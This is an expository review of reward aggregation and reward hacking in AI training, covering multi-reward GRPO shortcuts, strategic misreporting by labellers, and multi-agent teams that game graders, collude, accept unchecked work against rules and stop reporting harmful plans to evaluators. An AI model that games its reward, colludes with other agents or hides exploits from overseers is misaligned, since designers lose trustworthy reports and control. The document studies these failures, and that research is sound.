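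For language models, the preferences that get counted are largely those of the people who label the training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors produces a policy that follows an implicit aggregation rule, "not society's preferences". Wojtowicz and colleagues show in a model that training on pooled labels has the same effect on people's welfare as answering each question by picking a labeller at random and following that person's choice. Someone who supplies twice as many labels has twice the influence. The result assumes that the labelled questions resemble those the system will face in use, and that people's preferences are linear in a fixed set of features.

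A total can also go wrong when every score in it is accurate. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employees who divide their attention among tasks, some easier to measure than others. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains the opponents' worry: if the burden of work depends on an employee's total effort, a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may produce more pieces of lower quality, or take worse care of the machines.

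Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer has good measures of output and the employee responds strongly to bonuses. They also recommend grouping tasks by how measurable they are, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. Fixed pay doesn't work in reinforcement learning, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does learns nothing, whereas a teacher on a fixed salary may still teach well. Grouping tasks could work, but the team would no longer share a single reward.

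Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI. In their model, an agent divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities that its designers value, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let $w_i$ be the true weight of quality $i$, $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$ the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the true goal, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if the weights were

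$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if quality } i \text{ is measured}, \qquad (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if it is not}$$

Suppose the qualities are the welfare of three equally important districts, one of which has no traffic sensors. The controllers have 9 hours of priority to divide, and each district's benefit is the square root of the hours it gets. Total welfare is highest when each district gets 3 hours. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and every $w_i$ and $r_i$ is 1, the effective weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the controllers give the districts 4, 4 and 1 hours. Total welfare falls by only 4 per cent, from 5.2 to 5.0, but the district without sensors loses 42 per cent of its welfare. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, that district's share of the time approaches zero.

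Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their conclusion, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about goals left out of the reward, depends on competition for limited resources. If clearing traffic in a district with sensors also relieved traffic in a neighbouring district without them, the second district might lose little.

They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate, and 40 tools create at least 820. Designers who could check five qualities per tool would be able to check at most 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools and at most 24 per cent with 40. The argument assumes that each quality needs its own check, which seems too pessimistic where one test of the finished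 work can reveal many kinds of failure.

### Comparing the sum, the minimum and the product

A welfare function combines many people's welfare into one number, and the sum is only one such function. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train one policy on feedback from several groups. Besides the sum, it analyses the minimum, which counts only the worst-off group, and the product, known as Nash welfare. In its example, half the population values options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Each option's values add up to 1, so the sum ranks all three equally. The minimum and the product both pick B, the compromise.

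These rules also respond differently to a false score. The table below shows three choices, each between two options for three people. In each choice, one option has accurate scores and the other has a single inflated score.

| Option | True welfare | Measured welfare | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 | 512 |
| Y | 4, 4, 9 | 4, 4, 19 | 27 | 4 | 304 |
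| W | 5, 12, 12 | 5, 12, 12 | 29 | 5 | 720 |
| Z | 2, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 7 | 20 | 6 | 294 |
| P | 2, 10, 10 | 2, 10, 10 | 22 | 2 | 200 |
| Q | 1, 7, 7 | 5, 7, 7 | 19 | 5 | 245 |

Maximising the sum selects Y over X, because 10 imaginary points for the third person outweigh the real losses of the other two. Maximising the minimum or the product selects X. However much the third person's score were inflated, X would still have the higher minimum, because Y's minimum would stay at 4. Y would have the higher product only if the third person's score went above 32.

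All three people are worse off under Z than under W, but the minimum ranks Z higher because inflating the first person's score from 2 to 6 lifts it above W's lowest score, 5. The sum and the product still rank W higher, and the first person's score would have to reach about 15 to change that.

The product and the minimum both fail between P and Q. Under the product, an extra point matters more for someone with a low score. Going from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while going from 10 to 11 raises it by a tenth. This protects badly-off people when the scores are accurate, but it also means that an agent gains most by falsifying those people's scores.

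The safest rule therefore depends on which scores an AI system can inflate. If a few scores could become enormous, the minimum and the product are safer than the sum. If the system can most easily falsify the scores of people who are badly off, perhaps because they are least able to complain, the sum is safer.

Another advantage of the product is that unequal units don't change which option wins. Doubling Bob's scores doubles the product for both bus routes, so the northern route still wins, by 64 to 60 instead of 32 to 30. But the result depends on where each scale starts. If Bob's scores were 3 points lower, at 1 and 3, the southern route would win by 15 to 8.

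Designers can also keep the sum but add a floor, a minimum level of welfare for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total welfare subject to this floor, and they show that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. The policy with the highest total left some of these people worse off than if the system had chosen between answers at random. A floor prevented this but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more.

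A floor of 5 would also give the right result in two of the three choices in the table. It rules out Y, whose lowest score is 4, and it permits both W and Z, and W has the higher sum. In the third choice, it wrongly rules out P and permits Q, because a false score can make a person appear to be above the floor.

Another approach is to subtract a penalty for inequality from the total. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Clean Up, a game in which seven agents earn rewards by eating apples, but apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. When every agent trained on the summed reward, two or three of them did all the cleaning while the others ate. The paper then tested a method in which agents learn how much reward to share with one another. When this method was used to maximise the total minus the inequality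 penalty, the total was about as high as before, and the agents shared it much more equally. When it was used to maximise equality alone, the agents' rewards were nearly equal but they harvested few apples, so a measure of equality can also be a poor target by itself.

### When one reward is easier to earn than another

Adding scores can cause problems even if nobody falsifies them, because some scores are easier to raise than others. The clearest evidence comes from *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), which combined several rewards for one language model, not the welfare of several people. A primary reward checks whether an answer is correct, and an auxiliary reward encourages something else designers might want, such as brevity. Each reward is 0 or 1.

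In their theoretical model, the policy chooses among three actions, one of which earns nothing. A second action, such as a quick guess, always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary reward with probability $\eta$. The third, such as working through the problem, earns the auxiliary reward with probability $\eta$ and the primary reward with probability $\eta + (1-\eta)\rho$, where a lower $\rho$ means a harder task. Let $f$ be any symmetric rule for combining the two rewards, meaning one that treats them alike, and suppose it pays more for one success than for none. On average, guessing earns more than working by

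$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. Li and colleagues prove that training then ends with the policy always guessing, even if the policy starts out strongly inclined to work. The proof covers an idealised version of GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

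For example, when $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a simple sum gives guessing an average reward of 1.10 and working 1.01. If the designers value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, guessing is worth 0.19 to them and working 0.83. In a simulation where the policy initially worked far more often than it guessed, the true reward rose and then fell as guessing took over.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in real training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows the share of new problems the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

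| Training reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum of the two rewards | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.581 | 175 |

The model trained on the sum learned to guess without showing any working. A smaller Qwen model did the same. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, it wrote only 1, which is wrong. The larger model still solved more problems than before training, but only about a third as many as it did after training on correctness alone.

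Giving brevity a weight of only 0.1 didn't help in this test, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread. If none of the sampled answers to a hard problem is correct, their rewards differ only because of brevity, and after the division a difference of 0.1 counts as much as a difference of 1. Using the minimum of the correctness and brevity rewards also failed, and this is the same as using their product when both rewards are 0 or 1. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the minimum gives no reward for brevity alone. But it also gives no reward for a correct long answer, so a lucky short guess may be the easiest way to get any reward.

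Trust-Anchored Gating, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, pays for brevity only when the answer is correct. With $R_P$ for the primary reward and $R_A$ for the auxiliary reward, it is

$$R_P \, \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ here sets the size of the bonus. In the experiments $\lambda$ was 1, so a wrong answer earned 0, a correct long answer earned 0.5 and a correct short answer earned 1. Li and colleagues prove that in their model this rule leads the policy to work through the problem, from any starting point. On Qwen3-4B it solved 0.581 of the problems, against 0.220 for the sum, with answers 44 per cent shorter than those from training on correctness alone.

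The method also requires choosing a primary reward. Li and colleagues briefly train the original model on each reward separately and pick the reward that changes the model least, as measured by KL divergence. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will quickly move the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before. This procedure led them to choose correctness in every setting they tried, but they caution that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the designers' goal.

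These results apply to people's welfare only by analogy, and the analogy holds only partly. Suppose the two rewards were two people's measured welfare. Fairness would then require treating them alike. The theorem predicts that training would favour whichever person is easier to help. If both scores are accurate and both people count equally, a utilitarian should accept that result, because it gives the highest total. It becomes reward hacking when one person's score is easier to raise only because it is easier to fake. Trust-Anchored Gating would not be an acceptable remedy, because it would count one person's welfare only when another person was already doing well. Li and colleagues say that their method assumes a single primary reward, and they leave the case of several primary rewards to future work.

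### When nobody wants the total

Kwon and colleagues question whether people want an AI system to maximise a total, since commuters presumably care about their own journey times and not the average for the city. One of their examples shows why a total is useful and why people might reject it. Four drivers cross a city by either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it. Two drivers take each route, and everyone's journey lasts 65 minutes. The city then opens a shortcut that lets drivers use both narrow roads and neither wide one. Each driver gains by taking it whatever the others do, so all four take it, and everyone's journey lasts 80 minutes.

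Cars that minimised the total journey time would avoid the shortcut, and every journey would take 65 minutes. If one car took it, its passenger would arrive in 50 minutes, but two other journeys would take 75, and the total would rise from 260 minutes to 265. A car that minimises the total therefore makes its own passenger's journey 15 minutes longer than it could be, to save two strangers 10 minutes each. The cars are doing what their designers intended, so this isn't reward hacking, but each passenger would prefer a car with a different goal.

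A similar conflict arises when people differ in how patient they are. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who jointly run a hotel that earns each $3 million a year. Expanding it would cost each a one-time $1 million and raise their earnings to $6 million a year. Alice values each year's income at two-thirds of the previous year's, and Bob at one-third. Alice would expand immediately, and Bob never would. The plan with the highest total value is to wait two years and then expand, which neither would choose alone.

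A compromise that is nobody's first choice can still be a good decision, so these examples are weak evidence against the sum as a standard. But they show why people might want to mislead whoever computes it. If Alice claimed to value each year's income at 0.9 of the previous year's, her apparent gains from expanding would grow enough to give immediate expansion the highest total.

### When people misreport their preferences

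In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem for the people who label training data. The paper calls a method strategyproof if no labeller can gain by reporting false preferences, and it shows that existing methods for combining different people's feedback are not strategyproof.

Their smallest example has two labellers and two possible answers. Suppose the first labeller values only humour and the second only detail. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of humour and no detail. If both labellers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system learns to give A. Now suppose the first labeller claims to dislike detail as strongly as she likes humour. Her reported value for A falls to 0, which lowers A's total to 0.5, and the system learns to give B. She gets 0.75 instead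 of 0.5, and the second labeller gets nothing. Maximising the lowest individual value instead of the total is also vulnerable to this lie. If the second labeller values humour and detail at 0.5 per unit each, that rule selects A when both are honest and B when the first labeller lies.

The damage can be much greater than this. In another example, all the labellers but one strongly favour the same answer. The remaining labeller, who would benefit very slightly from a different answer, pretends to care intensely about a feature that only that answer has and that nobody values. That answer then gets the highest total, and average welfare falls from nearly the highest possible level to nearly zero.

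Preventing such lies altogether can sacrifice much of the achievable welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method (one that never rewards a lie) achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. Under this theorem, when there are at least three possible winners, the only deterministic voting rules that never reward a lie are those that always follow the same voter. Suppose that voter's favourite option is worth 1 to the voter and almost nothing to anyone else, while another option is worth nearly 1 to everybody. With ten voters, following that one person gives about a tenth of the available welfare.

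With extra assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues can do better. Their method estimates how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Exaggerating achieves little because an extreme report moves the median no further than a moderate one on the same side. Labellers can still gain slightly by exploiting estimation errors, but the possible gain shrinks as they provide more data.

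The assumptions are hard to satisfy. The system must be able to adjust every feature independently of the others, which it can't do if, for instance, adding detail always makes an answer longer. The guarantee that average welfare approaches the best possible level also requires the median preference to be close to the average. If a tenth of the population cares intensely about something that the rest mildly oppose, the median reflects only the mild opposition.

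Wojtowicz and colleagues use a simpler rule that counts only which answer each person prefers and ignores how strongly. Exaggeration then has no effect, and they prove that the rule is strategyproof. Ordinary training on pooled labels has the same property in the idealised case where labellers never make mistakes. Here too, the drawback is that intense preferences count no more than weak ones. If nine people would each gain 1 point from a decision and the tenth would lose 20, the decision would pass a vote by nine to one, even though it lowers the total by 11.

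In principle, such rules can lose an unlimited amount of welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested one of them, which picks the option a randomly chosen person prefers, on four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, language models' answers and trolley problems. In all four, the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible total. On kidneys and food donations, people mostly agreed about which option was better but differed in how much they cared.

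## What changes when many agents optimise the same measure?

All of these failures can occur when a single system optimises a total, but giving one reward to many agents creates further problems. A larger team may find a flaw in the grader sooner. Training then rewards every member for the exploit, including those that took no part in it, and a member that exposes the exploit loses reward along with the rest. Some exploits also need several agents to act together. Most of these claims follow from simple assumptions. Experiments have tested some of the steps, mostly on single agents or on language models not trained as a team.

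### Finding an exploit

Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of stumbling on an exploit during one attempt at a task, and the agents search independently. The chance that at least one of $n$ agents finds it is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

This is about 10 per cent for 10 agents and 63 per cent for 100.

*s³* (2026), a method for training groups of language models on problems with a checkable answer, rewards the whole team if at least one agent reaches the correct answer. It deducts up to a quarter of that reward, depending on how much text the team generated. If the checker accepted a wrong answer, a single agent submitting it would earn the reward for the whole team.

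The formula probably overstates the danger for a team of identical models, because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. In the extreme case, all the agents would find the exploit on 1 per cent of tasks and none would on the rest, so the chance would stay at 1 per cent however large the team. The formula also gives one agent making 100 attempts the same 63 per cent chance as 100 agents making one attempt each. But a team can be in many places at once, so if one junction in a city has a faulty traffic sensor, a team with a controller at every junction will encounter it.

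A model can also find an exploit once without learning it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this difference in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using a small language model that practised mathematics with another model as its judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, they calculated "exposure", the number of rewarded exploits to expect per training step at the start of training. They did this by multiplying the number of answers per step by how often the model produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it.

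In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit its judge, it first learned the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation set in, and by then the judge had rewarded the pattern between 234 and 804 times. The researchers first had to fine-tune the model on the patterns, because without this step it produced them so rarely that it learned none within 300 training steps.

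If the same rule held for teams, ten agents that each had a 1 per cent chance of producing the exploit would produce nearly ten times as many rewarded exploits per team attempt as one agent, and would learn the exploit in about a tenth of the time, ignoring noise. This is an extrapolation, because although Lyu and colleagues varied how often the model produced each pattern and how often judges accepted it, they trained only one policy and always used 256 answers per step.

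Models can also learn to hack during a long task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested three language models on 20 long series of games each. The models often needed several games, with wins and losses, before they discovered the hack. After using it once, they almost always used it again.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents cheated more often in teams than alone, even before they had seen a teammate's work. The study gave released language models programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code the instructions forbade could pass it. Of agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 33 per cent of those in teams of 4 and 16 in the first round.

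Vaid traced this effect to a single sentence rather than to teamwork. Only the teams had been told that a solution would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. In a further experiment, again before agents had seen anyone's work, 0 of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7 and 2 of 159 in teams of 256.

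Even if each agent rarely cheats, the chance that at least one agent in a large team will cheat can be high. If 256 agents each cheated independently at a rate of 2 in 159, that chance would be 96 per cent. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the calculation shows why designers can't judge a large team by how its average member behaves.

### One advantage for every agent

The simplest way to train a team on a shared reward is to give all its members equal credit for each result. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, did this with a language model that works as an organisation of up to nine agents, a chief executive and as many as eight specialists. The organisation makes 16 attempts at each task. In the usual form of this method, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

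$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

$R_i$ is the sum of the rewards all the agents earned in that attempt, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of that sum over the 16 attempts. Training applies $A_i$ to everything every agent wrote during the attempt, without estimating each agent's contribution.

Suppose 15 attempts honestly earn a reward of 2 and one earns 10 because an agent tricked the grader. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation about 1.94, so the attempt that earned 10 has an advantage of about +3.9 and the others about −0.3. Training makes the trick much more likely. Because the agents share the reward, the reviewer that approved the work without reading it also gets +3.9, as does a third agent that was tidying files.

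Over many attempts, the credit for tidying files should average out, because agents tidy files about as often in bad attempts as in good ones. The credit for careless approval does not average out if the trick succeeds only when the reviewer approves it. A common advantage can therefore teach some agents to game the grader and others to let them, even though neither behaviour is specified in the reward. This follows from the formula, but the Avalon-M1 experiments don't isolate the effect.

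In Avalon-M1, all the agents run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen so far. When training reinforces a trick that works for one specialist, the trick therefore becomes more likely for every agent that meets a similar situation. If each agent had its own network, only the agent that played the trick would learn it. Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights to a gene pool in which successful specialist roles are reinforced. It is hard to say how much this sharing matters in practice, because the researchers did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same computing budget for comparison. Agents can also copy an exploit from a teammate's code or notes without training, as Vaid found and as *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports.

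Shared weights may make gaming harder. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes one model trained in three roles. An actor translates a planning problem into a formal language, a judge predicts whether a planning program can solve the translation, and an editor repairs translations that fail. The actor can cheat by writing an easier problem than the one it was given. The paper's theorem concerns small changes to the weights that raise the actor's reward without making its translations more correct or affecting the judge and the editor.

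With three separate models, the largest such gain grows with the square root of the number of parameters in the actor. With shared weights, it grows at most with the square root of the small number of parameters that belong to the actor alone. If these were 1 per cent of the total, the limit would be a tenth as high. The theorem assumes that training the judge and the editor resists changes to the shared weights. That is plausible when each role has its own objective, as in this system. But when every role earns the same flawed reward, a change that inflates it benefits all of them, so the assumption has little support.

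### The cost of exposing an exploit

In the example with 16 attempts, suppose a teammate reports the trick and the designers cancel the points the trick earned. The team's reward falls from 10 to 2, and the agent that reported the trick loses as much as the agent that cheated. With separate rewards, the reporter would have lost nothing, and it might have gained if the agents were competing for a prize. Under the shared reward, attempts with a successful report score lower than those in which the trick goes unnoticed, so training makes reports less likely even if no agent decides to keep quiet.

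Designers could reward agents for reporting exploits, but adding that bonus to the shared reward would encourage the team to stage exploits in order to report them, much as people supposedly bred cobras for the bounty. If a report earns the team 9, an exploit that an agent stages and then reports earns 2 + 9 = 11, which is more than honest work or an unreported exploit would earn.

In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) show how agents respond when following a rule lowers their reward. Two copies of a language model work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent completes a task and then judges the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept work only after receiving the complete log of how its partner did it. The messages are too short to carry the log, so the only permitted verdict is to reject. Both agents see a reward that adds 10 points for each verdict that matches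 the truth about the work.

The work was correct in 87 per cent of episodes, so an agent that accepts it without looking earns an average of 8.7 points from its verdict, while one that obeys the rule earns 1.3. The better the agents are at their tasks, the more points they lose by obeying. If they were right 99 per cent of the time, the averages would be 9.9 and 0.1. The agents never approved each other's unchecked work at the start. They learned to do so from the feedback, through notes they kept between episodes, and over the ten episodes both accepted without evidence 65 per cent of the time.

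This experiment tests only part of the argument about silence. Accepting would have been just as advantageous if each agent had earned points only for its own verdicts, so the experiment shows the effect of a reward that penalises honesty but provides little evidence about the effect of sharing that reward.

Zarov and colleagues tested reporting more directly, in staged scenarios that were not part of training. When other agents planned a cyberattack, the share of runs in which an agent told the human evaluators fell from 77 per cent early in training to between 0 and 3 per cent in the later stages. Reports also almost disappeared in a scenario about taking control from a human committee, but in one about a doctored safety report they declined and then largely recovered. The agents still refused to take part in the harmful acts themselves. The researchers suggest that reporting fell because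 training never rewarded reports to outsiders. This differs from the explanation that reporting put agents at a disadvantage, and the experiments do not isolate the cause.

### A litter game

Some exploits require more than one agent. For example, suppose two cleaning robots, A and B, share a reward of 1 for every piece of litter either collects. A can collect litter or drop it, and B can stay in its own zone or follow A. The designers want clean streets, so the true value is the number of pieces collected minus the number dropped.

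| A | B | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects | Stays | 4 | 4 |
| Collects | Follows | 3 | 3 |
| Drops | Stays | 2 | 0 |
| Drops | Follows | 10 | 0 |

Suppose A collects and B stays. If A alone starts dropping litter, the reward falls from 4 to 2, because nobody picks up what it drops. If B alone starts following, the reward falls to 3, because both robots now search the same streets. Neither robot can raise the reward by changing its behaviour alone, so the honest outcome is a Nash equilibrium. But if both change at once, B collects everything A drops, the reward rises to 10 and the true value falls to 0.

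Better coordination therefore makes the outcome worse. A single program controlling both robots would compare the four rows and choose the last. Two robots that learn separately may never settle on that row, in which case the streets stay clean because the robots failed to coordinate.

How safe is the honest outcome? Let A drop litter with probability $p$ and let B follow with probability $q$. The average reward is

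$$4 - 2p - q + 9pq$$

Dropping more often raises this only if $q$ is above 2/9, and following more often raises it only if $p$ is above 1/9. Poor coordination therefore protects the team only if its members already behave well most of the time. If each robot tries its alternative 5 per cent of the time, the two alternatives coincide in only 1 attempt in 400, and training pushes both robots back towards honest work. If they start by acting at random, with $p$ and $q$ both at one half, training leads them straight to the exploit.

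Research on cooperation has long treated this barrier, called relative overgeneralisation, as a defect to remove. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that agents settle on a worse joint outcome because its actions yield a higher reward on average when the partner might do anything. In a three-action game analysed in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the best action is worth choosing only if the partner chooses it at least two-fifths of the time, but a partner that explores at random chooses it only a third of the time.

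A standard test is the climbing game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier proposed in 1998. In the version used in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), the best pair of actions gives a reward of 11, but an agent that plays its half of the pair alone risks a reward of −30. Safer pairs give 5, 6 or 7. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested two kinds of learner on a climbing game, with 50 runs of each, and both settled on an inferior pair. One of them had a central critic, a network that estimates the value of the agents' combined actions, but this did not help. The learner in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), which gives less weight to worse-than-expected results, reached the best pair.

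In these games the reward is the true goal, so reaching the pair with the highest reward counts as success. In the litter game, an algorithm equally good at finding such pairs would help the robots to drop litter and collect it again. This is an inference, because the experiments didn't include a flawed reward, but nothing in the algorithm distinguishes a flawed reward from a sound one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that coordination failures among agents with a common interest will become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. If so, any protection these failures now give against joint exploits will also weaken.

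Team size also matters more for joint exploits than for individual ones, because the number of possible pairs of agents grows roughly with the square of team size. Suppose an exploit needs any two agents to try something unusual in the same attempt, and each independently does so 1 per cent of the time. The chance of this happening is about 0.4 per cent in a team of 10 and 26 per cent in a team of 100, roughly a 60-fold increase. The chance that at least one agent tries something unusual rises less than sevenfold.

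### Manheim's five failure modes

David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes five failure modes in which several optimisers can defeat one another's goals: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. The paper allows agents to have different goals, and a shared reward affects the five modes differently.

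Accidental steering occurs when agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. It can happen even when the agents share a reward. In one of Manheim's models, each agent controls one variable and cannot see the others. The outcome improves as the sum of the variables rises, but collapses once the sum passes a threshold. For example, ten pumps might draw on one underground reservoir, which fails if they take more than 100 units a day in total. If every pump goes from 9 units to 11, the total rises from 90 to 110 and the reservoir fails, although no pump has made a large change. A shared reward for water delivered that day still goes up.

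Manheim adds that uncoordinated agents will tend to work on whatever the others are leaving alone, because the easy gains are there. A team therefore disturbs a system in many ways at once, and may push it well outside the range where anyone checked the measure. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, an earlier draft of the list, calls accidental steering particularly worrying when agents have closely related goals, even if those goals are aligned. Agents with one shared reward are the extreme case of closely related goals.

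Coordination failure, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, can also happen when the agents' rewards are identical. In Manheim's example, agents bid for parts of a fixed resource and then need money to exploit what they win. If two agents have 10 units of money each and both bid 5, each gets half the resource and has 5 units left. If both had bid 1, each would still have got half and would have had 9 units left. The waste lowers the measured reward as well as the true value, so it isn't gaming.

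The other three modes need an opponent and a victim. In adversarial misalignment, the opponent exploits gaps in the victim's picture of the world. In input spoofing and filtering, it feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. In goal co-option, it tampers with the victim's reward, its outputs or the computer it runs on. Agents trained only on one shared reward have no motive to do any of this to one another, but outsiders such as the taxi firm that copies bus transponders to get green lights still do.

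A shared reward removes the adversarial modes among teammates but can leave them intact between the team and its grader. The team can raise its reward by giving the grader misleading evidence, which is spoofing, or by altering the stored answers the grader marks against, which is co-option. Every member gains from either, because the reward is shared.

Manheim's list of five modes does not include the litter game. Manheim says the list leaves out strategies in which agents coordinate to manipulate a system, and doubts in the earlier draft that the five modes are exhaustive. This is a large gap for teams with a shared reward, since their designers are trying to get the agents to coordinate.

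### Noise slows the learning of exploits too

A shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell whether its own action helped, and this is as true of exploits as of honest work. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the variance of the signal that one agent learns from in a team of $N$:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

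The first term comes from the agent's own exploration and the second from the other agents' exploration. If the two variances are equal, an agent in a team of 100 needs about 100 times as many attempts to learn as precisely as an agent working alone. The paper confirmed the growth with $N$ in a simulated congestion game.

An older result is more pessimistic. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) shows that, in a simple game where each agent chooses between two actions, the chance of a training step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. If a reward arrives only when every agent chooses correctly, ten agents choosing at random will succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts and learn nothing from the others. An exploit that required ten agents to act in a particular way would be just as hard to learn.

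Large batches can overcome this kind of noise. Zarov and colleagues succeeded with a common advantage using batches that started at 200 tasks per update and rose to as many as 900, with 16 attempts at each task. They doubt that the method alone would work for hundreds of agents. More precise credit, such as a difference reward for each agent, would reduce the noise.

Adding agents raises the chance that one of them discovers the exploit, but it also makes the reward noisier, which slows learning. Suppose the reward is a sum over $n$ agents, any of which might stumble on the exploit. If the agents have separate networks, each finds the exploit no more often than it would alone but learns from a noisier signal, so it learns the exploit more slowly. If they share weights, the number of finds grows roughly in proportion to $n$. The typical size of the noise does too, because the reward is noisier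 and each update also adjusts for $n$ times as many actions. The two effects roughly cancel, so the team needs about as many attempts as a single agent. Accounting for noise therefore removes most of the tenfold speed-up that discovery alone suggested, though this is a rough derivation that assumes independent agents.

The cancellation fails for exploits that raise the score far more than honest work does. The number of attempts needed to detect an improvement is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a trick that adds 6 points needs only about a thirty-sixth as many as an honest improvement that adds 1, if the agents try both equally often. Noise therefore delays the learning of honest improvements more than the learning of these exploits.

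The single-agent experiments by Lyu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In 7 pairs the model learned to exploit its judge only on the hard problems, and there was no pair in which it did so only on the easy ones. On hard problems, an accepted exploit was often the only answer in its group to receive any reward, which gave it about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems.

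## Does giving each agent its own credit prevent gaming?

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared reward. The best methods, developed over decades of research, make large teams learn many times faster, but they don't prevent gaming. They only measure how much each agent raised the reward, so if the reward is flawed, agents given accurate credit still learn to exploit the flaw. Separate bonuses for individual agents can also add new flaws.

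### Free-riders and lazy agents

In economics, people free-ride because working means giving up leisure. Suppose ten partners split their firm's profits equally, and one of them could work an extra hour that adds 50 to the profits but takes up leisure that the partner values at 20. The group would gain 30 overall, but the partner would receive only 5 of the 50 and end up 15 worse off, so the partner doesn't work the hour. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that when nobody can observe effort, no rule for dividing exactly what the team earns will make everyone work as hard as they should. For every extra 50 the firm earned, it would have to pay each of the ten partners the full 50, or 500 in total. Holmström's solution needs somebody outside the team, such as an owner who keeps the profits whenever the partners miss a target.

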